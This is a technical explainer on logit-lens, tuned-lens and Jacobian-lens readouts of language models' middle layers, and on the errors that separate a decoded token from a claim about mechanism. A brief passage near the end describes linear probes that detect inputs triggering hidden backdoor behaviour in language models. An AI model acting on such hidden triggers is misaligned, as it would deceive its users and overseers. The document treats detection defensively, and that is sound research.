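# How prompts, context and polysemantic neurons distort token predictions read from a language model's middle layers

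## What a logit-lens reading is

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It computes each prediction in stages, called layers, and normally only the last layer's result is turned into words. The logit lens is a method for turning an earlier layer's result into words. For any layer and any place in the text, it gives a ranked list of the words the model would predict if the remaining layers did nothing. Researchers use these lists to follow how a prediction develops, and many describe the top word as what the model "believes" at that depth. But a word can also reach the top because of words in the prompt, the length of the text before the prediction, a bias in the decoding method towards certain words, or several unrelated concepts added together in one vector. Telling these causes apart requires knowing exactly what the method computes.

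### From text to scores

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, needs four tokens for "Colosseum" (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The transformer then turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. The first demonstration of the logit lens used the largest GPT-2, which has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, vectors of 1,600 numbers and 48 layers.

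Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier positions in the text (never from later ones), and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts add their output to the vector that was already there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, write the result after layer ℓ as a running sum:

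h_ℓ = h_0 + (Attn_1 + MLP_1) + … + (Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ)

Here h_0 is the token's starting vector and h_ℓ is the hidden state, or residual stream, at layer ℓ. Each layer's output stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it.

After the last layer L come three more operations. The final normalisation rescales the state to a standard size; the simplest kind divides it by the root mean square of its entries, while GPT-2's kind also subtracts their mean, and both usually include some learned weights. Then the unembedding matrix, W_U, turns the state into scores. It has one row per vocabulary token, and a token's score, or logit, is the dot product of its row with the normalised state. Last, the softmax function raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, which makes the scores into probabilities:

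output = softmax(W_U norm(h_L))

The model does this at every position. A ten-token prompt yields ten predictions, of which text generation uses only the tenth.

### The same decoder, applied early

The logit lens takes that formula and swaps in the hidden state of an earlier layer:

logit lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(h_ℓ))

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) derive the logit lens in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. Each layer adds an update to the hidden state, so h_{ℓ+1} = h_ℓ + F_ℓ(h_ℓ), and the final state is h_ℓ plus the sum of all later updates. The logit lens sets that sum to zero and decodes h_ℓ as if it were the final state.

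In a toy model, hidden states have two numbers, the vocabulary has three tokens, and the prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in". The rows of W_U are (2, 0) for "Paris", (1, 0) for "Rome" and (0, 2) for "the". At a middle layer the state is (1, 7). Its root mean square is 5, so normalisation gives (0.2, 1.4). The scores are 0.4 for "Paris", 0.2 for "Rome" and 2.8 for "the", and softmax turns them into a reading of about 86% "the", 8% "Paris" and 6% "Rome". The remaining layers add (6, −6), so the final state is (7, 1). This normalises to (1.4, 0.2), and the model assigns 75% to "Paris", 18% to "Rome" and 7% to "the".

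Some papers, including *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026), write the formula without the normalisation step. In the toy model, omitting this step doesn't change the ranking but raises the probability of "the" from 86% to above 99.99%, because the raw state is five times larger. Probabilities from two papers are comparable only if both normalise in the same way.

In practice, a reading is one cell in a grid of layers and positions. In one grid from Lincroft and colleagues, the layer-20 state at the token "Tower" ranks "France" first and "Paris" third, though neither is a likely next word after "The Eiffel Tower". So even a simple reading can contain something other than an early prediction of the next token.

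### What the lens showed in GPT-2

The blogger nostalgebraist (2020) introduced the method in *interpreting GPT* by running GPT-2 over part of the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. The very early layers sometimes gave nonsense, such as "Garland". Others gave shallow guesses, words of the right part of speech or register. By somewhere in the middle, the guess was usually good, and the later layers refined it. For example, after "We train GPT-3, an aut", an early top token was "oreceptor", which later layers replaced with the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", the top token was "million" before the last layers replaced it with a comma. The correct word was "billion".

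The improvement is not always steady. In a passage that repeats the phrase "when people say plasma", GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the word became the top prediction only in the very last layers, even though it was already in the prompt. The readings also almost never resembled the input, even after one layer. At first, nostalgebraist took this to mean that the model discards the input immediately. He softened the claim after readers suggested another plot, which showed that the input token often kept a rank in the hundreds or thousands, fairly high among 50,257 tokens.

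These observations are of a model from 2019, and Belrose and colleagues could not get plausible predictions with the plain lens from several later model families. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) re-examined the question in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, using a trained lens on four models, the newest of which was Llama 3 8B. In Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top tokens at the first layer were among the ten most common tokens in the language, compared with 33% of the final predictions, and later layers changed about 80% of those early predictions. They interpret the early tokens as statistical guesses by the model, though a lens that favours common tokens could produce much the same pattern.

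The logit lens is not guaranteed to work. A model could rotate its vectors arbitrarily at every layer and undo the rotations at the end. It would compute exactly the same outputs, but the logit lens would produce gibberish. nostalgebraist gives two reasons why trained transformers tend not to do this. The first is the residual connections described above, which add each layer's output to the existing vector. Leaving the vector unchanged is the easiest thing for a layer to learn, so the same coordinates tend to keep the same meaning from layer to layer. The second is weight decay, a training penalty on the squares of the weights. Several small changes incur a smaller penalty than one big change of the same total size, so training favours moving the vector gradually towards the output.

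Later measurements fit this account. In Pythia 6.9B, Belrose and colleagues compared each layer's update with the direction that would reduce the prediction error fastest. In every layer, the update pointed at least slightly in that direction 95% of the time or more. The alignment was weak (the absolute cosine similarity never exceeded 0.05) but far stronger than expected by chance in a space with that many dimensions. They also deleted layers one at a time, and only deleting the first did serious damage.

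The logit lens shows, in nostalgebraist's words, "some of what is going on, not all of it". It can only express a state as vocabulary tokens, so anything in the state that does not align with a row of W_U is either missed or shown as some other token. Superposition, the packing of more features into a state than it has dimensions, makes this problem worse.

### The tuned lens

The toy model shows the most basic way a reading can miss something. Suppose the layers after the middle one only swap the two numbers in the state. Then (1, 7) becomes (7, 1), and the middle state already contained everything needed for "Paris". The logit lens still gives "the" because it decodes the state as if no swap would follow.

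The tuned lens learns such changes from data. Belrose and colleagues began with the zero in the derivation above, which is an arbitrary choice: if later layers add some non-zero vector on average, a constant is a better stand-in for them than nothing. They therefore added a learned constant vector b_ℓ for each layer, and then a learned matrix A_ℓ to convert between the coordinates of layer ℓ and those of the last layer. A matrix and a constant together make an affine map:

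tuned lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ))

The language model itself stays frozen. Training adjusts only A_ℓ and b_ℓ, and its aim is to bring the reading as close as possible to the model's own final output. It measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a final distribution p and a reading q, this is the sum over all tokens v of

p(v) log(p(v) / q(v))

The KL divergence is zero when p and q are identical and grows as q puts too little probability on tokens that p favours. In the toy model, the logit-lens reading is about 2.5 bits from the output. A tuned lens could learn the swap and reduce that to zero.

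The training target also determines what a tuned-lens reading means. The reading is the best available forecast of the final output from the state at layer ℓ, so it can give an answer that the model has not yet computed. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) keeps to the logit lens for that reason, because it examines how close each state already is to one from which the answer can be read directly, rather than what the state will turn into.

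### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, take a third route. They measure what happens downstream when one nudges a hidden state. A Jacobian is a table of such effects: its entry in row i and column j gives how far the i-th number of the final state moves for a tiny change in the j-th number of the earlier state. A change at position t can affect the final state at t and at every later position t′. The lens uses an average over all of these:

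J_ℓ = average over prompts, t and t′ ≥ t of ∂h_{final,t′} / ∂h_{ℓ,t}

Jacobian lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

The default average covers 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens each, drawn from text like the model's training data. If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, the formula reduces to the logit lens. This is the case at the last layer, so the two lenses agree there, as *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out.

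The averaging matters because a transformer is not linear, so the Jacobian differs from prompt to prompt. According to Gurnee and colleagues, the Jacobian on a single prompt reflects both the model's general tendency to put a concept into words and the concept's particular use in that prompt. For example, a prompt might ask for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. If the state contains "France", strengthening that concept on this prompt mostly makes "Paris" more likely. Over a thousand unrelated prompts, such local effects average out and leave the one that recurs, which should be that "France" itself becomes more likely, now or a few words later.

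It can wash out other things too. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, warn that an average Jacobian need not behave like any of the Jacobians that went into it. For any direction v of unit length, they split the strength of the lens's response into three factors:

‖J_ℓ v‖ = a(v) · ρ_τ(v) · ρ_c(v)

The factor a(v) is the average size of the effect of a nudge along v. The other two factors, ρ_τ and ρ_c, lie between 0 and 1. ρ_τ is high when the effect stays the same from one later token to the next, and ρ_c is high when it is the same in different contexts. Suppose that in the toy model the later layers swap the two numbers on half of all prompts and leave them alone on the rest. A nudge along (1, 1) has the same effect on every prompt, so ρ_c is 1. The effect of a nudge along (1, −1) is reversed on half the prompts, so the effects cancel on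 average and ρ_c is 0. The averaged lens therefore discards the direction (1, −1), although that direction decides between "Paris" and "the" on every prompt. It turns the state (1, 7) into (4, 4), a tie between the two words.

A Jacobian-lens reading is a list of words that the state tends, across many contexts, to make the model produce at some point. It is a poor forecast of the next token. When Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the tuned lens matched the model's next-token probabilities best at every depth, and the Jacobian lens did worse than even the plain logit lens through most of the network. They count this in the Jacobian lens's favour. They found that on prompts with an unspoken intermediate step, the tuned lens tends to "skip ahead" to the answer where the Jacobian lens shows the step. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026)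 treats the two lenses as complementary, and adds that a reading from any lens is only an observation and does not by itself establish a causal mechanism.

### Measures of a reading

A full reading assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary, so researchers summarize it. The crudest summary is the top token. Rank keeps more information, since a token ranked third out of 50,257 has clearly left some trace in the state. Some authors plot the rank of the correct token and others, including nostalgebraist, plot the rank of the model's final top token, so it matters which one a plot shows. KL divergence uses the whole distribution. Swapping the two distributions changes the result, so KL is not a distance in the ordinary sense, and a curve of KL against depth does not measure how far the prediction has moved.

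Two further measures each pick out a layer from the readings at one position. Say the top tokens at layers 1 to 7 are "the", "the", "Rome", "Paris", "France", "Paris", "Paris", and the right answer is "Paris". The first-correct layer is 4, where "Paris" first becomes the top token. The settling layer is 6, because the top token stays the same from layer 6 onward. *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models* (Kongmanee, 2025) uses the term "depth of refinement" for the gap between the first correct prediction and the final, stable one.

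A first-correct layer does not always exist, and where it does, it depends on the lens. *Darkness Visible* (2026) reports results for both lenses on 204,800 tokens in a 12-layer model. Halfway through the model, at layer 5 (counting from 0), the logit lens ranked the right token first 8.6% of the time and the tuned lens 16.2%. At the last layer, both did so 39.0% of the time. The tuned lens never ranked the right token first at any layer in 53% of cases. It did so at some layer in the other 47%, but at the last layer in only 39%, so in roughly one case in twelve the right token ranked first at an earlier layer but not at the last.

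Belrose and colleagues call the settling layer the prediction depth, and Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Beyond The Top-1*, call it the saturation layer. Chen and colleagues use the whole distribution instead of the top token. Their settling depth is the first layer where the Jensen–Shannon divergence (a symmetric relative of KL) between the reading and the final output is 0.5 or lower. A token counts as settled by this definition even if the divergence rises above 0.5 again in a later layer.

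Lioubashevski and colleagues extended the idea to lower-ranked tokens in GPT2-XL and found that tokens tend to settle in order of rank. In one case, "toy" settled in first place at layer 44, "ball" in second at layer 45 and "ribbon" in third at layer 46. The same ordering appeared, more weakly, in a copy of GPT2-XL with random weights, so some of this regularity comes from the architecture rather than training.

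## From a decoded token to a claim about mechanism

Rank, first-correct layer and settling layer all describe readings. Researchers usually also want to explain what the model had computed by a given layer and how that led to its answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) makes a claim of this kind in a figure caption, stating that the lens "reveals the current belief of the model", though perhaps a noisy one in early layers. A claim about mechanism has to meet a higher standard. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) requires a step-by-step causal chain from cause to phenomenon, not just a statistical correlation.

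A small example shows how far apart the two are. Lincroft and colleagues ran a workshop on the logit lens for thirteen philosophy graduate students, one of whom wanted to know whether gender stereotypes turn up in a model's middle layers. The student gave Llama-3.1-8B the prompt "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:". Several layers ranked "steward" highly before the final layer settled on "co", presumably the start of "copilot". It is tempting to conclude that the model first thought of a woman on an aircraft as cabin crew and then corrected itself. That conclusion needs four premises:

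1. Decoding: the lens converts this layer's states into tokens correctly.
2. Origin: the model computed the content that the token names. It did not simply come from the prompt or from the lens.
3. Role: the content is a prediction or belief, and not material that the model holds for another purpose.
4. Use: later layers use the content to produce the output.

Any of these could be false here. If the middle layers store information in their own format, "steward" may be an artifact of decoding. If "steward" also appears without the three gendered pairs, it comes from the word "pilot" and has nothing to do with women. The state might represent a general idea of people who work on aircraft rather than a guess at the next word. The answer was "co", so "steward" may have played no part in producing it. The student was "not sure how I could use this to draw firm conclusions".

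### A model that the lens cannot read

Decoding can fail completely even when the model works perfectly. For example, *interpreting GPT* describes an imaginary model that rotates its vectors at every layer. The rotation loses no information, because reversing it recovers the original vector exactly, but the logit lens decodes the vector without reversing the rotation.

In the toy model, the unembedding rows are (2, 0) for "Paris", (1, 0) for "Rome" and (0, 2) for "the". Suppose a middle layer already holds (7, 1), the state that gives 75% "Paris". A second model does the same computation but stores this state rotated by 90 degrees, as (−1, 7), and rotates it back before the unembedding. Both models answer "Paris" with the same probability, but at the middle layer the lens gives 75% "Paris" for the first model and 92% "the" for the second.

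A failed reading still produces a top token, because softmax probabilities always sum to 100%. A reader would notice the failure if that token were gibberish, but "the" looks like a sensible early guess.

*SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) proved that one can rotate a transformer's hidden states without changing its output. Rotation preserves a vector's length, so a normalisation that only divides by length gives the same result, rotated. One can then build the rotation into the weights by applying a rotation matrix Q wherever the model writes to the hidden state and the reverse rotation, Qᵀ, wherever it reads from it. The paper uses this to shrink models, because after a suitable rotation some coordinates matter so little that one can delete them.

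This theorem alone does not defeat the lens. It uses one rotation for the whole model, and the unembedding matrix is one of the parts that read from the state. The state becomes Qh, the matrix becomes W_U Qᵀ, and the two changes cancel:

(W_U Qᵀ)(Q h) = W_U h

A logit lens that uses the new matrix therefore gives the same readings as before. Changing the readings requires a different rotation in each block. The residual connections must then change too, because each one adds the state in its old coordinates to a sum that uses new ones. *ProcrustesGPT* (2025), another compression method, makes this change to keep the model's outputs the same, but ordinary transformers don't include it.

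Yukhimchuk, Shulga and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy from Symmetry*, use rotation to hide text from the company that runs the model. The user's computer rotates the token vectors with a secret matrix, the server runs all the layers on the rotated states, and the user's computer reverses the rotation on the result. An attacker on the server who compares states with the public token vectors is using something close to a logit lens. In tests on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, the share of tokens that attackers could recover within ten guesses fell from over 35% to at most 1.3%. The models' perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose by 0.4% after fine-tuning.

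Trained models show milder versions of the problem. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) examines a model that makes predictions from tables of data. A probe, a small model trained to extract one property from hidden states, could recover the answer at layer 5, but the logit lens converged on it only around layer 8. The paper interprets this gap as a sign of inefficient computation. Equally, the answer could be complete at layer 5 but need three more layers to be converted into output coordinates. Some newer models run several residual streams in parallel, so they have no single vector to decode. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) warns that most existing interpretability methods do not directly apply to these models.

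A missing token is therefore weak evidence that the information is missing. A relevant token is better evidence that the information is present. Even if a state uses different coordinates from those the lens decodes, it is unlikely to produce one particular relevant word out of 50,000 by chance, unless the lens tends to produce that word anyway.

### Where the content came from, and what it is for

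Even correctly decoded content may not depend on anything the model has learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a study in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and the standard analysis of the time found brain regions that predicted emotion. The paper reports a similar result for BERT, a language model, with random weights. A simple probe trained on its states for 300 sentences from film reviews could still predict, to some degree, whether each was positive or negative. The words of a review indicate its sentiment, and even a random network preserves some information about them. The logit lens has no training step that could pick up this information, but a word from the prompt can appear in its readings in much the same way.

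The label for the content can also be slightly wrong. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses probes trained to tell true statements from false ones. The probes did badly on negated statements, probably because they had learned some other property that correlated with truth in the training examples. A lens has a similar weakness because its output is limited to tokens. The token "Paris" might stand for the city, for France or for tourism.

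It can also be a mistake to treat a token decoded from the middle layers as a draft of the next token. In one experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through "crookedly", the Jacobian lens gave "orange" as the top token across a range of layers, even though the model was about to write "edly", the next piece of the word. The reading switched to "edly" only in the final layers.

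A claim about mechanism can still hold even if its premise about the decoded token's role is false. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the same model's middle layers showed "spider", a word found in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6, so the model was using "spider" even though it was not a prediction. Here "spider" is best described as an intermediate step, and calling it a "belief" adds nothing.

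### Content that the model overrules

There is a good argument that the model uses the token decoded from a middle layer. At the last position of a prompt, the hidden state is part of the sum that produces the output. Apart from the final normalisation, which divides all the scores by the same number, a token's final score is its score at layer ℓ plus what later layers add. In the toy model, the middle state (1, 7) gives "the" a score of 14 before normalisation, and later layers subtract 12. "Paris" has a score of 2, and later layers add 12. The middle state's score for "the" therefore contributes to the output, but later layers cancel most of it.

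At the last position, a reading describes something that feeds into the answer, though that something may not survive the later layers. A state at an earlier position can affect the answer only if attention carries information from it forward.

Cancellation would explain the cases in *Darkness Visible* where the right token ranked first at an earlier layer but not at the last. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) studied letter counting, a task where models seem to lose the right answer much more often. They tested Llama, Qwen and Gemma models from 2024, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, on prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The right answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, and the models did about as well as random guessing. Most of the Qwen and Gemma models nearly always answered "1", while the Llama models spread their answers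 almost evenly.

Linear probes nevertheless recovered the count at the last token of the word. In most layers of every model, they were right more than 80% of the time on words they had not seen in training. They could recover the count even when the model went on to answer wrongly.

Datta and colleagues used the logit lens on about 100 wrong answers to find where the model lost the correct one. They tracked the probability of the model's answer minus that of the correct answer. This difference grew mainly at the end of the model. In Qwen2.5-3B, the last layer's attention heads added about 9 percentage points and its MLP another 8. In Llama 3.2 3B, the last MLP accounted for nearly all of the increase, about 7.5 points. They conclude that late components suppress a correct answer the model has already computed.

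The evidence for suppression is weaker than it looks. The sample contains only wrong answers, so the wrong answer's lead in probability over the right one must end above zero and must widen somewhere. The only finding is where it widens, and that depends on the lens. If the middle layers use a format the lens can't decode, both answers will have probabilities near zero there, and the gap can only widen late. The gap can also widen without suppression. If the wrong answer rises from 1% to 50% and the right one from 1% to 20%, the gap grows by 30 points even though the right answer has also become more likely.

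The high probe scores were also measured at the end of the word, but the model predicts the answer at the end of the prompt. In Qwen2.5-3B, probe accuracy at that later position was below 80% in every layer, which Datta and colleagues interpret as a moderate loss of information between the two positions. Part of the count may therefore never have reached the position where later layers could suppress it. Some of the probes' success might also come from word length, since longer words tend to contain more of any given letter. The study did not include control tasks, which test what a probe can learn from random labels. Replacing states with those from other prompts gave some support for late suppression, most clearly in one attention head of Qwen's last layer.

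The count was decodable, but the models mostly failed to use it, whether because it was suppressed or because it was only partly delivered. Anyone who predicted the answer from the decoded count would have been wrong most of the time. Whether a model uses a decodable concept can also depend on the task. "Spanish" appeared in Claude's readings during four tasks on a Spanish passage, but swapping it for "French" changed the answers in only two.

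### Four kinds of error

These problems need different remedies, even though they could all be called confounding. In the claim under test, the prompt leads the model to form some content, and that content leads to the output. The reading is taken from the middle layers, but nothing in the model depends on it.

Confounding in the strict sense occurs when the prompt produces the reading by one path and the output by another. In the prompt "Paris is lovely in spring. The Eiffel Tower is in", attention might copy "Paris" from the first sentence into a middle layer, while a later layer retrieves the answer from information about the tower stored in the model. The reading and the output would then agree every time, even though neither depends on the other. The prompt influences every hidden state, so a shared cause is a problem only when it acts through separate paths. The remedy is to change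 the prompt so that the two paths give different tokens, for instance by replacing the first sentence with "Rome is lovely in spring".

Decoder bias is a measurement error. It comes from the lens, which plays no part in the model's run, so it affects the reading but not the model's computation. Testing more prompts makes the reading more precise but does not remove the bias. If the bias is the same for two prompts, it cancels when their scores are compared at the same layer. It may not cancel between layers, so a bias that changes with depth can look like a prediction taking shape.

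Context length usually changes how strongly the prompt affects the content, or the layer at which the effect appears. Suppose that a token reaches first place at layer 20 in short prompts and at layer 28 in long ones. Both results are real, but their average, layer 24, describes neither. Reporting results separately by length avoids this problem. Length is also a confounder if it differs between the groups being compared, for example if all the hard questions are also the long ones.

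With polysemanticity, a reading can be accurate without revealing which features produced it. Suppose a state of two numbers can hold three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The state (1, 1) could then contain the third feature alone or the first two together. Scores depend only on the state, so every token gets the same score in both cases, and even the complete list of scores cannot distinguish them. Statisticians call this non-identifiability. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes it as several incompatible explanations fitting the system equally well, and treats it as the deepest of the field's statistical problems. Choosing between the explanations requires an extra assumption, such as that few features are active at once, or an experiment on the model.

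The same difficulty arises with ordinary words. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) examines the scores that Qwen3.5-2B gives to "bug" and "insect" after "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a". "Bug" has a single score for both its senses. If that score is 4, software faults might contribute 5 and insects −1, or software faults 1 and insects 3. The paper's method estimates these contributions and reports the part of the score it cannot explain.

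Researchers seldom state in their papers which of these possibilities they have ruled out. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, examined ten well-known interpretability papers and found none with a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims. Five treated a measure of success as support for a causal claim without separating the two. Lin and Liu chose the ten by hand, and none of the methods they covered was a lens. They report the same absence in 30 further papers, but this adds little because the coders had only titles, abstracts and publication details. Their slogan, "Validation is not identification", still applies to lenses. Even if a reading matches the final output on every prompt, "Paris" could have arrived there by two separate paths.

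### What a reading can support

Lens readings are still useful. A logit-lens reading takes one matrix multiplication per layer, on states the model has already computed. Because the logit lens has no trained parameters of its own, it cannot learn the task the way a probe can. When it shows a relevant word, that word is already in the format the model uses for output. Gurnee and colleagues, who built the Jacobian lens to improve on the logit lens, still found the logit lens "quite useful in practice". It captured much of the same structure as the Jacobian lens, but less reliably, especially in earlier layers.

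It is also useful for finding things to test. Of the ten workshop participants who finished the tutorial, nine found signs of potentially interesting behaviour on prompts of their own. Barez and colleagues recommend using probes to generate hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses by intervening on the model. They consider the logit lens correlational too, so the same advice applies to it.

How much more a reading needs depends on what one wants to say with it:

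| Claim | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Decoded as if it were the final state, this state gives "Paris" | No premise: this is what the logit lens computes |
| This reading forecasts the answer on prompts of this kind | No premise, but a measured success rate on new prompts |
| This state carries information about Paris | Decoding, and assurance that the lens did not supply the token |
| The model has worked out "Paris" by this layer | Decoding and origin |
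| The model is predicting "Paris" at this layer | Decoding, origin and role |
| Content about Paris that the model computed here helps to produce its answer | Decoding, origin and use |
| The model's early belief in "Paris" produces its answer | All four |

*What do your logits know?* (2026) makes only the first of these claims when it defines the logit lens. That claim is true even of the rotated model, but uninformative there.

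Predictions can be useful even when they don't explain the mechanism. Barez and colleagues describe work on language models with a hidden trigger that makes them misbehave. Simple linear probes distinguished triggered inputs from normal ones, scoring over 99% on a measure where guessing scores 50%. A safety filter can rely on that separation even if the model doesn't use the direction the probe found, provided the separation also holds on inputs unlike those in the test.

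## How the decoder favours some tokens and fails in some layers

The logit lens uses the model's final normalisation and unembedding matrix, which were both fitted to final-layer states during training. Their quirks do little harm at the last layer, because training also adjusted the earlier layers to work with them. When the lens is applied to a middle-layer state, the same quirks can raise the scores of tokens that the state does not specifically support. Before claiming that a state carries information about Paris, one therefore has to rule out that "Paris" came from the lens itself.

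### Where the bias comes from

One quirk is that the rows of the unembedding matrix differ in length. A token's score is the dot product of its row w and the normalised state h, which equals

score = ‖w‖ · ‖h‖ · cos θ

where θ is the angle between them. The length of h is the same for every token, so the ranking depends on how well each row lines up with the state and on how long the row is. In the toy model, the rows are (2, 0) for "Paris", (1, 0) for "Rome" and (0, 2) for "the". Add a fourth token, "Lyon", with the row (0.8, 0.8), and take the normalised state (1, 1). The row for "Lyon" points in exactly the same direction as the state, while those for "Paris" and "the" are 45 degrees off. But "Paris" and "the" each score 2, "Lyon" scores 1.6 and "Rome" scores 1. "Lyon" gets 22% of the probability, and the two tokens with longer rows get 33% each.

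Tokens with long rows also tend to get the highest scores when the state contains nothing relevant. If the numbers in the state are random noise, the scores are random too, and they vary more for tokens with longer rows. Suppose the scores are normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 1 for most tokens and 2 for a few whose rows are twice as long. A long-row token then scores above 3 about 6.7% of the time, roughly fifty times as often as an ordinary one (0.13%). *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, suggests that more likely tokens may have longer rows, which would favour them in any list of top tokens.

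Another source of bias is a constant. In GPT-2 and many other models, the final normalisation ends by adding a learned vector β to every state. If ĥ is the state just before that step, the scores are

W_U (ĥ + β) = W_U ĥ + W_U β

The second term is the same for every prompt and every layer. If it favours common tokens, every logit-lens reading starts with a bias towards them.

Normalisation also hides how strong a state's content is. The states (1, 7) and (0.01, 0.07) both normalise to (0.2, 1.4), so a faint trace produces the same confident reading as a strong signal. If one number in a state is very large, normalisation can also shrink the others so much that they have less effect on the reading. The toy model's final state, (7, 1), gives 75% "Paris". Suppose the state has a third number, 70, the row for "the" is (0, 2, 0.5), and the other rows have a zero in third place. The state then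 normalises to about (0.17, 0.02, 1.72), and the reading becomes 49% "the" and 28% "Paris".

Real models have such numbers. In *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) looked for them in the last layer of eight language models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They called a dimension an outlier if its value was among the most extreme 1% in the layer on at least half of 50,000 texts. Pythia-12B had 36 outliers among its 5,120 dimensions. With all the other dimensions set to zero, the model predicted only 195 different tokens, and chose "the" for 15,272 of the texts. With only the 36 outliers set to zero, the number of different predictions rose from 7,504 to 11,116, and accuracy fell from 43.0% to 34.3%. The outliers consistently push the model towards common words, but the other dimensions can override them. In OPT-13B and Gemma 9B, however, removing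 the outliers barely changed accuracy.

Most of these dimensions are not outliers in earlier layers. A middle-layer state may therefore lack the usual push towards common words, in which case the logit lens would give rare ones too much probability. Gupta and colleagues found this pattern in the early layers of Pythia-6.9B, where the logit lens gave common tokens much less probability on average than the final output did, and most of its top tokens were outside the thousand most common. They offer a simpler explanation for the rare top tokens: when the lens fails to decode a state, its top token is almost random, and nearly all tokens are rare. Either way, the direction of the bias has to be measured for each model and layer.

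### How Belrose and colleagues measured it

Belrose and colleagues proposed such a measure in 2023. They averaged the lens's probabilities over many positions in many texts, did the same for the model's final output, and took the KL divergence between the two averages. If a model gives "the" 5% on average, an unbiased lens should too, even though the two may differ at any single position. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens had a bias of 4 to 5 bits at most layers. For comparison, the average outputs of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 12 billion parameters, differed by 0.0068 bits.

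They used this result to question whether readings are beliefs. A rational agent's beliefs should not change in a predictable direction. If a lens always gives "the" too little probability at layer 10, anyone who knows this could make money by betting on "the" at the lens's odds.

A high bias score could come from the lens or from the model itself. If a model's middle layers really did favour certain tokens and its later layers corrected for this, the score would also be high. The tuned lens had a much lower bias, but this doesn't show which explanation is right, because its training pulls its readings towards the final output whatever the middle layers contain.

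The logit lens also gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 in GPT-Neo-2.7B. In BLOOM 560M and OPT 125M, the top token in more than half the layers was often the input token, the one the model had just read. This failure is easy to miss. If the text so far ends in "Paris" and the top token is also "Paris", the state may only be carrying a copy of its input.

Belrose and colleagues traced the decoder's failures to two changes between layers. The first was that a few dimensions had very large values, and these dimensions were spread unevenly through the network. In Pythia 12B, two of them appeared at layer 4 and dominated the statistics of every later state. The second was a gradual drift, which became visible when they removed those two dimensions. The way the remaining dimensions varied together was less similar the further apart two layers were, and it often changed sharply at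 the last layer.

The tuned lens addresses both problems with its learned matrix and constant. It had consistently lower perplexity than the logit lens, and it produced readable predictions from BLOOM and GPT-Neo. The researchers also checked whether it relied on the same information as the model. In Pythia 410M, they found the directions that most affected the lens's reading at layer 18, then erased each one from the model's hidden states. Directions that affected the lens more also tended to affect the model's output more, with a rank correlation of 0.89.

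Later work confirms the gain on ordinary text. In *Darkness Visible*, the tuned lens ranked the right token first 9.0% of the time at layer 0, against 3.0% for the logit lens. *LatentLens* (2026) found an exception in language models that also accept images, which they turn into a series of vectors and process alongside the text. Tuned lenses trained on about 1.15 million of these vectors were little or no better than the logit lens at producing interpretable words. In one model they helped in early layers, but from layer 24 onward the share of interpretable readings fell by 31 to 44 percentage points. This is probably because such models are usually not trained to predict anything at image positions, so their final output there is a poor target for a lens.

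### Lenses that skip ahead

Even on text, matching the final output can be the wrong aim for a decoder. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a prompt that required it to think of Mars to reach the answer "red". The Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens showed "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but fragments such as "vah" before 58% of the way through the model. The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% onward. "Mars" appeared in some of its lists, but ranked below words related to the output.

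They repeated the comparison on six sets of prompts, each with a known intermediate step that was in neither the prompt nor the answer. The tuned lens recovered the fewest steps, and almost none in the two sets where the next token was a full stop or a line break. An early "red" from the tuned lens therefore shows only that the answer can be predicted from the state.

Nanda explains the difference using the example of a context in which the model represents basketball. Regression, which the tuned lens resembles, predicts what the final layer will contain in such a context, including everything that later layers usually compute there. A Jacobian measures what the model would become more likely to say if the basketball content were very slightly stronger. Such a small change should not trigger much further processing, so the result stays closer to what the state contains now.

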